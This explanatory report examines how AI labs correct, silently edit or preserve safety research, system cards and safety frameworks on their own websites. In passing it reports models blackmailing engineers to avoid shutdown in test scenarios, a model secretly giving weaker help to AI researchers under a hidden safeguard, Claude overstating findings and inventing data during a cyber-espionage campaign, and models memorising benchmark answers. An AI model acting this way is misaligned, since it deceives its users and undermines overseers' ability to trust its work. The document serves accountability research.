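# How frontier AI labs correct, change and preserve the safety research they publish on their own websites

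## What do labs publish on their own sites, and what keeps the text fixed?

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish much of their safety research on their own websites. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all do this. Some of the pages are long papers with many authors, and others are notes of a few paragraphs that were never meant to become papers. The publisher of a journal article registers a permanent identifier for the text and normally issues a notice if the text later changes. A page on a lab's own site has no outside publisher to do this. The lab can reword the page, add to it or take it down, and readers learn of the change if the lab tells them or if somebody kept a copy.

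Anthropic and OpenAI set up their own research sites partly because existing outlets were unavailable or unsuitable. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, says on the front page of its Transformer Circuits Thread that it would once have submitted its interactive articles to Distill, an online machine-learning journal, but began making websites after Distill went on hiatus. In *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a member of OpenAI's alignment team recalls finding more safety research at the company than expected, much of it too short or too informal for the main company blog.

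### Five kinds of document

A *research post* is any safety finding, note or report that a lab publishes on a site it controls, without outside peer review. The most polished posts are hard to tell from journal papers. A 2026 post by Anthropic on improving safety training after its Claude 4 models has a long list of authors, a correspondence address and an introduction that builds on earlier experiments, in which models in fictional scenarios blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Other researchers cite posts like this much as they cite papers. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, cites an Anthropic article with its authors, year and a link, and gives "Transformer Circuits Thread" in place of a journal name.

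Labs also publish informal notes. Anthropic's interpretability team collects its notes under the title *Circuits Updates*. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists nineteen editions between May 2023 and June 2026. At the start of the July 2025 edition, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the team asks readers to treat the results as they would "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, and not as a mature paper. The team made the same request at the start of the April 2024 edition, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), and the June 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

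The request concerns how far readers should rely on the results. It doesn't cover whether the text might change, and some of the notes contain figures that readers may want to quote. In the June 2026 edition, for example, the researchers compared two ways of summarising a model's internal activity, one over a whole conversational turn and one token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). They asked another model to use each summary to pick the right turn out of ten. It scored 74% with the turn-level summary and 95% with the token-level one.

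Labs differ in what they claim for their informal work. Anthropic describes its Alignment Science Blog as a place for research notes and early findings that do not warrant a full publication, although the blog also lists large papers. *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment blog, compares the blog to a lab notebook but also promises "rigorous research contributions", a stronger claim than Anthropic makes. In a lab notebook, a careful scientist dates every entry and strikes out mistakes without erasing them, but OpenAI does not commit to this in the post. Google DeepMind's safety researchers mostly post informal work straight to LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, as one of them explains in the LessWrong thread. Those posts therefore sit on another organisation's server, though authors can still edit them.

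In an *incident report*, a lab describes something that went wrong and what it did next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that can work on its own for long periods. Staff found failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's research index also lists findings on a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The exact wording matters more in these reports than in most research posts, because outsiders cannot repeat an incident the way they can try to repeat an experiment.

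A *system card* is the document that a lab publishes with a model to report its safety tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, covers disallowed content, attempts to get round the model's safeguards and health advice, among other topics. A *safety framework* is a lab's standing policy on dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them; OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In the card, OpenAI treats the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, a level defined in the framework. If OpenAI moved the threshold in the framework, the card's meaning would change even if its text stayed the same. For the biological safeguards, OpenAI refers the reader to another page, the system card for GPT-5.

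### What a reader sees when the text changes

The lab controls the text in all five cases. What a reader sees after a change varies a great deal, even within one company.

In a *correction*, the lab fixes an error and tells the reader so. In an *update*, it adds or replaces material and announces the change, whether or not anything was wrong before. The GPT-5.4 card documents an update only minimally. In the section on the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, a line dates an update to 24 April 2026, seven weeks after publication. The card has no *changelog* (a dated list of what changed between versions), no *redline* (a copy with every change marked) and no older text to compare.

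In this section, OpenAI reports that an automated monitor reading the model's reasoning is somewhat worse overall at detecting safety-relevant behaviour than it is with GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI suspects that much of the drop in two of the tests comes from flaws in how it grades them, and says it will leave both tests out of future system cards until it has improved them. A reader cannot tell from the page which of these statements were there in March, and OpenAI may only have replaced a chart. Without the old text, the reader cannot know whether this was a *material change*, meaning one that alters what a text claims or commits its author to, rather than its spelling or layout.

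A *silent edit* is a change to published text at the same address, or under the same version label, with no notice to the reader. The term implies nothing about motive. OpenAI, for example, disclosed an edit to its post *Hello World* in a LessWrong thread, but the page itself has no note of the change. Soon after the blog's launch, a commenter in the thread quoted the post's opening sentence as saying that OpenAI researches "how we can develop and deploy increasingly capable AI", including AI that can improve itself. The commenter objected that a safety team should first ask whether this can be done safely. An OpenAI researcher agreed that the post should have addressed the point, and replied that the team had now updated it with a link to an earlier statement on safety. Today the sentence includes the word "safely", with the earlier statement in a footnote.

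Labs also publish documents as files, often PDFs. The equivalent for files is a *same-label re-upload*, in which the lab replaces the file with one that has different text but keeps the same address or version label.

A lab can also leave the old text alone and publish something new. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team published a note revising its method for training sparse autoencoders, which are tools that split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The method in the team's 2023 article, *Towards Monosemanticity*, fixed the length of certain vectors at one. The team now let their lengths vary and counted them in the penalty that keeps the features sparse, which it considered its most important change. Publishing a separate note keeps the 2023 article intact as a record of what the researchers did, but readers who don't know about the note will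 follow an outdated method unless the article links to it.

### The devices that fix a scholarly text

Scholarly publishers have several ways to handle these problems. The oldest is the *version of record*, the text that the publisher designates as the article. NISO (2008), the American standards body for information services, distinguished seven stages in the life of a journal article, including a Version of Record and a Corrected Version of Record, so a corrected article has its own label. The working group describes journal articles as a fixed record of a body of work at a moment that the scholar chooses, according to the document's text on GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue.

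*Numbered versions* suit work that keeps changing. In a draft revision of its terms, NISO (2024) observed that a single version of record had become less relevant with the growth of preprints, papers that authors post before peer review. The draft introduced numbering that separates minor changes from major ones. STM (2024), a trade association of academic publishers, supported both the numbering and leaving editors to judge which changes count as major. Readers can therefore see from a version number that a paper changed, but how large the change was remains a matter of judgement. The number is still useful when a paper changes after someone has reviewed it. In a review of biology papers in the July 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic warns that its researchers worked from versions available in December 2024 and that at least two of the papers have since gained new analyses.

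A *DOI*, or digital object identifier, is a registered permanent name for a document, which the publisher must keep pointing to the document's current address. Crossref, which registers DOIs for many publishers, says in *Become a member* that members must maintain addresses and descriptions over the long term. It adds in its community forum that they must also continue to provide access to whatever they have registered. A DOI gives readers a lasting link to the document, but the publisher can still change the text.

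Eve points out in *Crossref DOIs, persistent discovery, and the digital preservation of 7.5 million items* that a DOI stops working when the publisher goes out of business if no preservation service holds the content. To guard against this, Crossref's members promise their best efforts to deposit their content with an outside archive, which is a rather weak obligation. The archives listed in Crossref's *Archive locations* include CLOCKSS, Portico and the Internet Archive. If a member stops hosting a text, Crossref can point the DOI to the archive's copy.

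The last device is the *linked correction notice*. Crossref's *Maintaining your metadata* asks publishers to register updates, retractions and withdrawals. Registration attaches the notice to the article's record, where library catalogues and reference software can find it.

Lab sites make little visible use of any of this. In the table, "none shown" means that no such device appears on the site's index or at the top of a page. A lab may still keep older versions privately or deposit copies without announcing it. "Not established" means that the evidence is not enough to answer yes or no.

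| Site | What identifies a page | Version of record or version number | DOI | Outside archive | Linked correction notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research pages | Date, category, sometimes author | None shown | None shown | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI alignment blog | Ready-made reference with authors, month and address | None shown | None shown | None shown | None shown; one edit disclosed on a forum |
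| Anthropic research pages | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Alignment Science Blog | Month in the index, authors on the post | None shown | None shown | None shown | Not established |
| Transformer Circuits Thread | Month in the index, authors on each piece | None shown | None shown | None shown | None shown; a later note may revise an earlier article |
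| Google DeepMind blog | Date and category | None shown | None shown | Not established | Not established |
| Google DeepMind safety team on Medium | Short posts, mostly about new papers | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Labs use dates more than any other device to fix a text. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, has a date, a category and an author at the top. Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of a research partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute has a date and a category. But a publication date doesn't prevent later changes to the text, and even the date can mislead. For example, the *Circuits Updates* for August 2024 went out on 6 September, according to the feed that RSS Parrot relays.

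Some of the research has a fixed copy elsewhere. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind safety paper, is on arXiv, the open repository for research papers, where it is listed as submitted on 31 October 2025. That copy would stay the same if Google DeepMind rewrote its own posts about the paper. Most informal notes and system cards have no such copy because they exist only on the lab's site.

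OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems had an effect that mostly faded in more realistic tests. Others working on the method will want to cite this negative result, and the post ends with a reference they can copy, which lists nine authors, the date March 2026, the name of the blog and a web address. That address may stop working (*link rot*), or it may still work but show different text (*content drift*). Content drift is worse for readers in one respect, because it is harder to notice than a dead link.

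The first remedy available to outsiders is a *snapshot*, a dated copy of a page kept by someone other than its owner. A *hash* is a short code that anyone can compute from a file and that changes if the file changes at all. If two people compute different hashes from what should be the same PDF, their files differ, but they need to compare the files to see where.

### Changes to the model

A safety claim can also go out of date when the lab changes the AI system but not the document. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI cautions that its scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores published at their launch. The card gives GPT-5.2 a score of 63.3% on HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 realistic health conversations. An earlier document may give a different figure even if OpenAI has edited neither document, because the company may have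 changed the model in between or because results may vary from run to run, as OpenAI warns for some of its tests. Scores can also differ because the test has changed. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its benchmark for attempts to get around a model's safeguards with a harder one.

A *silent model update* is an undisclosed change to a deployed system. Detecting one requires asking the system the same questions at different times and comparing the answers, whereas a silent edit can be found by comparing two copies of a text.

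## How do labs announce corrections, and do the corrections reach people who cited the error?

A lab can correct research on its own site by fixing the text and adding a dated note, releasing a new version with a changelog, or leaving the old page unchanged and withdrawing the claim in a later post. Someone who opens the original page after the correction will see a dated note if they scroll down to it, and a changelog if the new version is at the old address. They won't learn about a withdrawal in a later post unless the lab links to it from the old page. None of these methods alerts someone who has already read and quoted the page.

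### One sentence in Anthropic's espionage report

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a web page for general readers that links to a longer report. It describes how hackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to get into about thirty companies and government agencies, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

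The page originally gave the speed of the attack as "thousands of requests per second", but it now reads "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". If the actual rate was about three requests a second, the first wording overstated it by a factor of hundreds.

Anthropic announced the change in a note at the foot of the page, dated 14 November 2025. The note lists the correction to the speed and an extra link to the full report, added near the top. This is a good correction by most standards, because Anthropic calls the mistake an error, dates the fix and quotes both the old and new wordings, so later readers can work out what earlier readers saw. But the corrected sentence isn't marked, so a reader who stops before the end of the page won't know that it changed.

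The full report is a thirteen-page PDF with the same title. In a copy from 13 November, Anthropic already described the peak of the attack as thousands of requests, at a rate of "multiple operations per second". The PDF has no changelog, but this mistake was only on the web page, so the PDF needed no correction. Readers could have caught it on the first day by comparing the two documents.

Anthropic corrected the request rate from thousands per second to several per second, but kept the conclusion it had based on the original figure. The page still describes the speed as "simply impossible to match" for human hackers. In the PDF, Anthropic calls the request rates physically impossible and treats the tempo as proof that the AI was working autonomously, without a person directing each step. A person typing couldn't make even several requests per second, but ordinary software for finding security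 holes works at least that fast, as a reader on one discussion forum objected. The corrected rate is therefore much weaker evidence of autonomy than the original. Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, because it had other evidence, such as the amount of stolen data going into the model compared with the small amount of text coming out.

The two documents also differ on a point that the edit note leaves out. Anthropic reports in the PDF that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made up data, but writes on the web page that Claude "occasionally" invented login details or presented public information as secret. The web page still had this milder wording in June 2026. The difference matters to anyone judging how capable the attackers' system was, because Anthropic considers these failures an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

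The note may also have a smaller omission. Before the fix, a forum user pasted the passage into a discussion, where the sentence about speed starts with "The AI made". It now starts with "At the peak of its attack, the AI made", which limits the claim to the busiest moments. If the pasted copy is accurate, Anthropic narrowed the claim in two ways and listed only one. Labs write their own edit notes, so readers need an old copy of the text to check them.

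### Where the two wordings went

The error was on the page for about a day. Anthropic seems to have corrected it fairly early on 14 November. A Fortune story stamped 9:53 a.m. Eastern time that day, *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case* (Smith, 2025), quotes the corrected sentence. This is good evidence but not proof, because news sites sometimes revise stories without changing the time stamp.

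On the same Friday, the New York Times' DealBook newsletter, *A.I. Agents Usher in a New Era of Cyberespionage* (2025), carried the old wording. Its staff wrote that the AI could make "thousands of requests per second", a rate that people could not match. They had quoted Anthropic accurately, and may have read the page a few hours before Fortune did.

The newsletter's text is also in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems. In March 2026, four months after Anthropic's correction, the database's copy still had the old figure and no note about it. The Times may have since corrected its own page, which a stored copy wouldn't necessarily show. But people consult the database long after the news has passed, and many of them will have no reason to suspect that Anthropic withdrew the figure within a day.

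One participant in the forum discussion pasted the original passage, and another later pointed out that Anthropic had corrected it. Readers of the thread can see both wordings because someone happened to go back to the source.

The old figure stayed in circulation despite a prompt and clear correction, though three examples are too few to show how often each wording spread. A formal notice like those journals register with Crossref would not have solved this problem either, because newspapers don't consult library catalogues to check a quotation from the day before.

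### OpenAI withdraws a benchmark, then its replacement

OpenAI corrected its advice on coding tests in later posts. SWE-bench is one of the best-known benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. The model gets the code from a public software project and a description of a real fault in it, then has to write a fix. It passes if the fix satisfies tests that it can't see. OpenAI used SWE-bench under its Preparedness Framework to track whether models could act on their own, so a mistake in the benchmark could affect a judgement about safety.

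OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) reported that many SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible. Some descriptions left out needed information, and some tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the sample. It released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified and described them as "verified to be non-problematic by our human annotators". Its GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

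Eighteen months later, OpenAI concluded that many of these tasks were faulty after all. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the full set. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the official solutions or task descriptions from memory. The models had evidently seen them in training, so a higher score could mean that a model remembered more of the test. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test made by Scale AI.

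OpenAI withdrew this recommendation after four and a half months. In February it had warned that SWE-Bench Pro was not perfect, but preferred it mainly because models seemed to have memorised less of it. OpenAI had not yet published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks like its audit of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports one. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and the review judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Human engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and wrote that "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro". The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to 8 July 2026.

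OpenAI worded the retraction about as plainly as a journal would and explained the evidence in detail. However, the retraction comes in a sentence near the end of the post. The title and summary are about flawed tasks and don't mention that OpenAI withdrew a recommendation.

The older pages are a bigger problem. On 5 August 2026, four weeks after the retraction, the page that introduced SWE-bench Verified still presented the 500 tasks as verified and had no visible link to either of the later posts. Near the top was the line "Updated February 24, 2025", with no explanation of what OpenAI had updated. A reader could easily think this meant the company maintains the page, but the date is a year before OpenAI published the audit that undermined the benchmark. Anthropic's edit note is also dated, but it explains what was wrong.

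The February 2026 post recommends SWE-Bench Pro in the summary under its title. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since added a link there to the retraction, because the latest copy consulted dates from 8 June, a month before the retraction. The July post refers back to the earlier advice, so readers can follow the whole story if they start with the newest page, but not if an old citation takes them to the 2024 page.

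### Who noticed the withdrawals

Specialists could also find out from other sources. On its page *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" next to the name. OpenAI's own introduction to the benchmark had no such warning in August. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before the retraction. Artificial Analysis had found that some models were copying solutions from the software projects' records of past changes.

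Others had built on the test in the meantime. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, prepared the benchmark for its public dashboard. CAIS staff fixed problems in the software that runs the tests and checked their set-up by reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. None of that work was wrong, but the test's faults affect the reproduced scores too. An organisation that relies on a benchmark needs to hear about a retraction more than a casual reader does, but it has no formal way to be notified, so it depends on the news or on someone checking OpenAI's site.

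The objection to SWE-Bench Pro was public long before OpenAI accepted it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on LessWrong the day after the February recommendation. On the same page, someone who audited the whole benchmark reports that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, and that the maintainers did not reply when told. OpenAI's estimate is higher partly because it also counts tasks whose tests are so lenient that incomplete fixes pass. Without these, OpenAI's two reviews would give roughly 23% and 25%, close to the top of the outsider's range. This agreement makes the finding more credible, although the two audits used different definitions.

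News coverage helped in this case. The press had repeated Anthropic's error, but here The Stack and The Decoder reported the correction. A leading lab's reversal on a popular test is more newsworthy than a change from "thousands per second" to "multiple per second" at the bottom of a page.

### Errors in research findings

Corrections to research results themselves are harder to find. The clearest case concerns *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), one of the founding papers of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. In it, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues tried to work out exactly how very small language models make their predictions. They concentrated on *attention heads*, which move information from one token to another. They found that some heads, which they named *induction heads*, look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that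 followed it will come next. These heads appeared only in models with at least two layers, because an induction head relies on the output of a head in an earlier layer.

One of the paper's authors later acknowledged, in an online discussion with other researchers, that the team had misunderstood the induction heads in its two-layer models because of a bug in software the author had written. The software miscalculated the Frobenius norm, a measure of the overall size of a matrix (a grid of numbers). The author had added the error to a list of corrections to make to the team's past papers. The author also maintained that the general account of induction heads was sound, and that the team had chosen the model as a simple case study, not as a typical example.

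A journal would normally print a correction notice for this sort of error. The paper's web page has none at the top or in the opening summary, where the finding about induction heads first appears. A notice beside the two-layer analysis would help readers who study that part closely, but it would do little for the larger number who cite the paper for its main ideas.

Anthropic's interpretability team returned to the paper in the July 2025 edition of *Circuits Updates*, but for a different purpose. In 2021, the researchers had no way of splitting a model's activity into interpretable features, so they used a more indirect test of whether a head copies tokens. They multiplied three matrices, W_U W_OV W_E. First W_E turns a token into the model's internal representation, then W_OV applies the head's change to it, and W_U turns the result into predictions about the next token. If the head copies,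 putting a token in makes the same token more likely to come out, so the product should have mostly positive *eigenvalues*, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions without turning them.

By this measure, 10 of the 12 attention heads in a one-layer model were copying. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that positive eigenvalues were strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have them and still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

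In the 2025 note, Anthropic explains why the method was reasonable. A copying head takes a feature that detects X and produces a feature that makes the model say X. In a matrix with the detecting features along one side and the saying features along the other, most of the large numbers fall on the diagonal, so the eigenvalues are positive. In small models, individual tokens are a fair substitute for features, so the 2021 calculation approximated this one. Anthropic adds that induction heads can match on the token before the current one as well as on the current token.

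The note reinterprets the earlier ideas, and Anthropic says the aim is to make them clearer. The note does not mention the bug or withdraw any result, so a reader looking there for a correction of the software error would not find one. Readers also can't assume that a newer piece on the same subject addresses every known problem in the older one.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has ever announced a correction to a research result on its Alignment Science Blog, or whether OpenAI has on its alignment blog. If there are no notices, the findings may have held up, or the authors may have fixed mistakes without recording it on the page. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged their edit to *Hello World* in a reply to a critic on LessWrong, and the bug in the 2021 paper was also acknowledged in a reply to other researchers. In both cases the people involved were open about what they had got wrong or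 left out, but most people who cite the work will never see a reply in a discussion they aren't following.

### When the card was right and the model changed

A changelog would be more useful for a system card than for most documents, because readers often download the card and quote passages from it months later. If the changelog were complete, readers who returned to the card could tell whether a passage they had quoted had moved or changed.

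The card for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, shows why even an accurate card may need an amendment. According to the card, Claude would identify requests for help with developing the most advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Outside researchers objected strongly because this hidden safeguard could spoil someone's work without their knowledge. Anthropic apologised in a statement to the magazine WIRED and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) recorded the reversal on 11 June in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

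Anthropic posted more detail on X. When the safeguard was triggered, users would now see their request go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Developers using the model through their own software would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. It had chosen a hidden one to release the model quickly while blocking few legitimate requests, and it now considered that the wrong decision. Willison regretted that the restriction itself stayed in place.

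It is unclear whether Anthropic amended the card. If it didn't, a reader who relies on the card alone will believe that Fable 5 still gives some researchers worse answers in secret. Deleting the passage would hide the launch policy from people who used the model for AI research in its first days, and they need to know that the safeguard may have affected their results. A dated note beside the original description, explaining that Anthropic had ended the secrecy but kept the restriction, would serve both groups.

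## What have labs changed without saying so?

OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and within hours removed a sentence calling it "not a frontier model" from its system card. The edit is unusually well documented because several people had already saved the first version.

### The sentence in the GPT-4.5 card

In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a researcher at the non-profit lab Ai2 recalls that the model's system card appeared before the live presentation and the launch post. In this first version, OpenAI (2025) began the section on dangerous capabilities with "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM". (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.) In the same sentence, OpenAI said the model improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold.

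OpenAI's first reason was that GPT-4.5 had no new frontier capabilities compared with the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The second was that GPT-4.5 did worse than OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and deep research systems on most of the tests in that section.

Interconnects pointed out that the card linked from the launch post no longer had the opening sentence. The news site VentureBeat also reported the deletion, as did *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025), a Fortune story stamped 8:23 p.m. Eastern time on launch day. None of the three quotes any replacement wording, so OpenAI may have cut the sentence without replacing it. VentureBeat mentions "notable differences" between the two versions but describes only the missing sentence.

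Readers could check these reports against the original text. VentureBeat attached the first version to its story, Interconnects linked to it, and Readwise, an app for saving articles, still has a copy of OpenAI's original text. A copy only helps if it dates from before the edit. A Hugging Face staff member had re-hosted a PDF of the card, Hugging Face's *GPT-4.5-System-Card*, by 28 February, but both versions were in circulation by then, so the date alone doesn't show which one it is.

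Kahn wrote that OpenAI's reasons were unclear. According to VentureBeat, an OpenAI spokesperson said the line had turned out to be inaccurate. It isn't obvious which part was wrong. OpenAI still calls GPT-4.5 its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" on the web page for the *GPT-4.5 system card*, so the mistake was presumably in the frontier label or the efficiency figure.

In June 2026 that page had no note of the change. Its risk ratings match those in the first version: medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and autonomous action. So the deletion doesn't seem to have changed OpenAI's overall verdict on the model's safety. A day after the launch, Waters (2025) still reported in *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet* that, according to OpenAI, the model did not qualify as a frontier model, although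 OpenAI had already deleted that wording.

The charitable explanation is that the first file became public before OpenAI had finished the text. VentureBeat calls the first version a leak, and the quick replacement fits that account. But the copy has a title, a date and OpenAI's name as author, and the sentence reads like a considered judgement backed by test results. Sceptics can also point to a commercial motive for removing it, because it was poor advertising for a model that OpenAI was selling at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. But if the sentence was wrong, as OpenAI maintains, removing it was a correction, and OpenAI should have told the card's readers.

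### Why "frontier" mattered

Whether GPT-4.5 counts as a frontier model depends on which of two senses of "frontier" is used. Kahn says the term refers to systems at the leading edge of capability, and by that standard OpenAI's original sentence was defensible. Interconnects argues that GPT-4.5 is a frontier model, mainly because it was the biggest model the public had ever been able to test.

How labs define "frontier" matters because they write their safety frameworks for frontier models. The label made little practical difference for GPT-4.5. OpenAI published a system card and ran its dangerous-capability tests even while calling the model non-frontier, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to an earlier version for seven days.

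Seven weeks later, in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. TechCrunch originally reported that statement in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*. Reece (2025), an OpenAI customer, linked to the story on 15 April and called the omission a little concerning, since he valued the cards even though they gave an imperfect picture.

OpenAI built GPT-4.1 for developers, and it scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*, so it was more than a minor release. The encyclopaedia article *GPT 4.1* says the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had done too little safety testing and hated "the precedent this sets". It adds that two outside teams, one led by the Oxford researcher Owain Evans and the other at the security start-up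 SplxAI, later found evidence that GPT-4.1 might be more misaligned than GPT-4o, meaning more prone to behaviour its developers did not intend. A system card might not have shown this, but it would have given the two teams OpenAI's own results to compare with theirs.

OpenAI had withdrawn the label from GPT-4.5, with a brief remark to the press, and then used it to explain why GPT-4.1 had no card. OpenAI could have added a dated note to the GPT-4.5 card explaining what was wrong with the label there, so that readers could judge whether it fitted GPT-4.1.

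### Nine files that changed under the same label

The record is more systematic for safety frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve AI developers' frameworks and computed a hash for each file. His main measure, the silent revision rate, concerns changes between one labelled version and the next. He also found nine cases in which a framework was re-uploaded under the same version label.

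| Developer and document | Date of the changed copy | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy 1.0 | 20 July 2024 | Newer comparison scores in support of a threshold on a coding test |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 | 1 November 2024 | A link to version 1.0, added to the changelog |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | 13 February 2025 | The spelling of a contributor's surname |
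| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework 1 | 26 February 2025 | Repairs to garbled text, such as "lor" for "low or" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | 28 March 2025 | An added page recording a corrected link |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 28 March 2025 | Seven differences, two of them material |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 | 2 April 2025 | A line missing from the table of contents |
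| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | 11 June 2025 | Punctuation and a passage duplicated by a fault in the PDF |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | 22 August 2025 | "AISI" deleted from a list of organisations |

Most of these changes are repairs rather than policy changes. Microsoft's readers were better off with the new file. Google DeepMind's March re-upload was hardly silent, because the company added a page noting the corrected link.

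In the main text of his study, Zhu describes two of the nine re-uploads as material. But in the appendix that lists them, he marks two passages as material, both in Meta's file. By that count, only one of the nine files changed materially.

The more important of Meta's two edits narrowed the range of models the framework covers. The framework originally applied to models that match or exceed the capabilities of frontier systems. Meta deleted "match or", along with "most advanced" elsewhere in the statement of scope, so the framework then covered only models that exceeded the frontier. A new Meta model exactly as capable as its best competitor would have been covered in February 2025 but not by the end of March, even if it was Meta's best model.

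The second edit changed Meta's condition for holding back a model. Meta had originally promised not to release a model externally if tests showed that it gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome". Meta replaced this phrase with "a threat scenario", which normally means one particular way in which a catastrophe could come about. The new wording could be stricter, because it may be easier to show that a model helps with one described scenario than with a catastrophe in general. It could also be looser, because the original promise would have applied to a model that made a catastrophe more likely in a way Meta had not described, and the new one might not.

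Meta also changed "i.e." to "e.g." in its definition of "net new", a test that a catastrophic outcome had to meet. The edit turned a complete list into a list of examples, which may have widened the definition. Zhu judged the change not to be material.

Some evidence suggests that this was ordinary copy-editing. In the same round of edits, Meta switched to American spelling and rephrased a sentence about benefits, and an editor cutting spare words might not have realised that "match or" set the framework's scope. Meta also openly announced a bigger change when it stated in the changelog for its 2026 framework that the rule for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Even so, Meta kept the label 1.1 on a text with a narrower scope, so anyone who cites "version 1.1" could mean either text. Of the nine files, this one most needed a notice, whatever Meta's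 reason for the change.

### The missing "AISI"

xAI replaced its August 2025 framework within two days of publishing it. The only difference is that "AISI" had gone from a list of organisations with which, according to xAI, topics for its biological-weapons filter "were identified". AISI is the usual abbreviation for the UK government's AI Security Institute, though Zhu does not spell it out.

Zhu judged the deletion not to be material, because his rules count only changes that affect a commitment, and a statement about past work is normally not one. Removing the name would have counted if xAI had promised to work with AISI in future, because the rules treat the loss of a third party as material. The deletion was still material in the broader sense, because in the second file xAI no longer claimed that a government institute had helped it choose what its filter should block.

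Most likely, the first file was wrong or the institute had not agreed to be named. Two days is about how long it might take for someone to complain and for xAI to fix the file. Even if so, a critic could object that readers of the first version came away believing a government body had contributed to xAI's safeguards, and that xAI never told them otherwise.

### Versions listed in a changelog but no longer available

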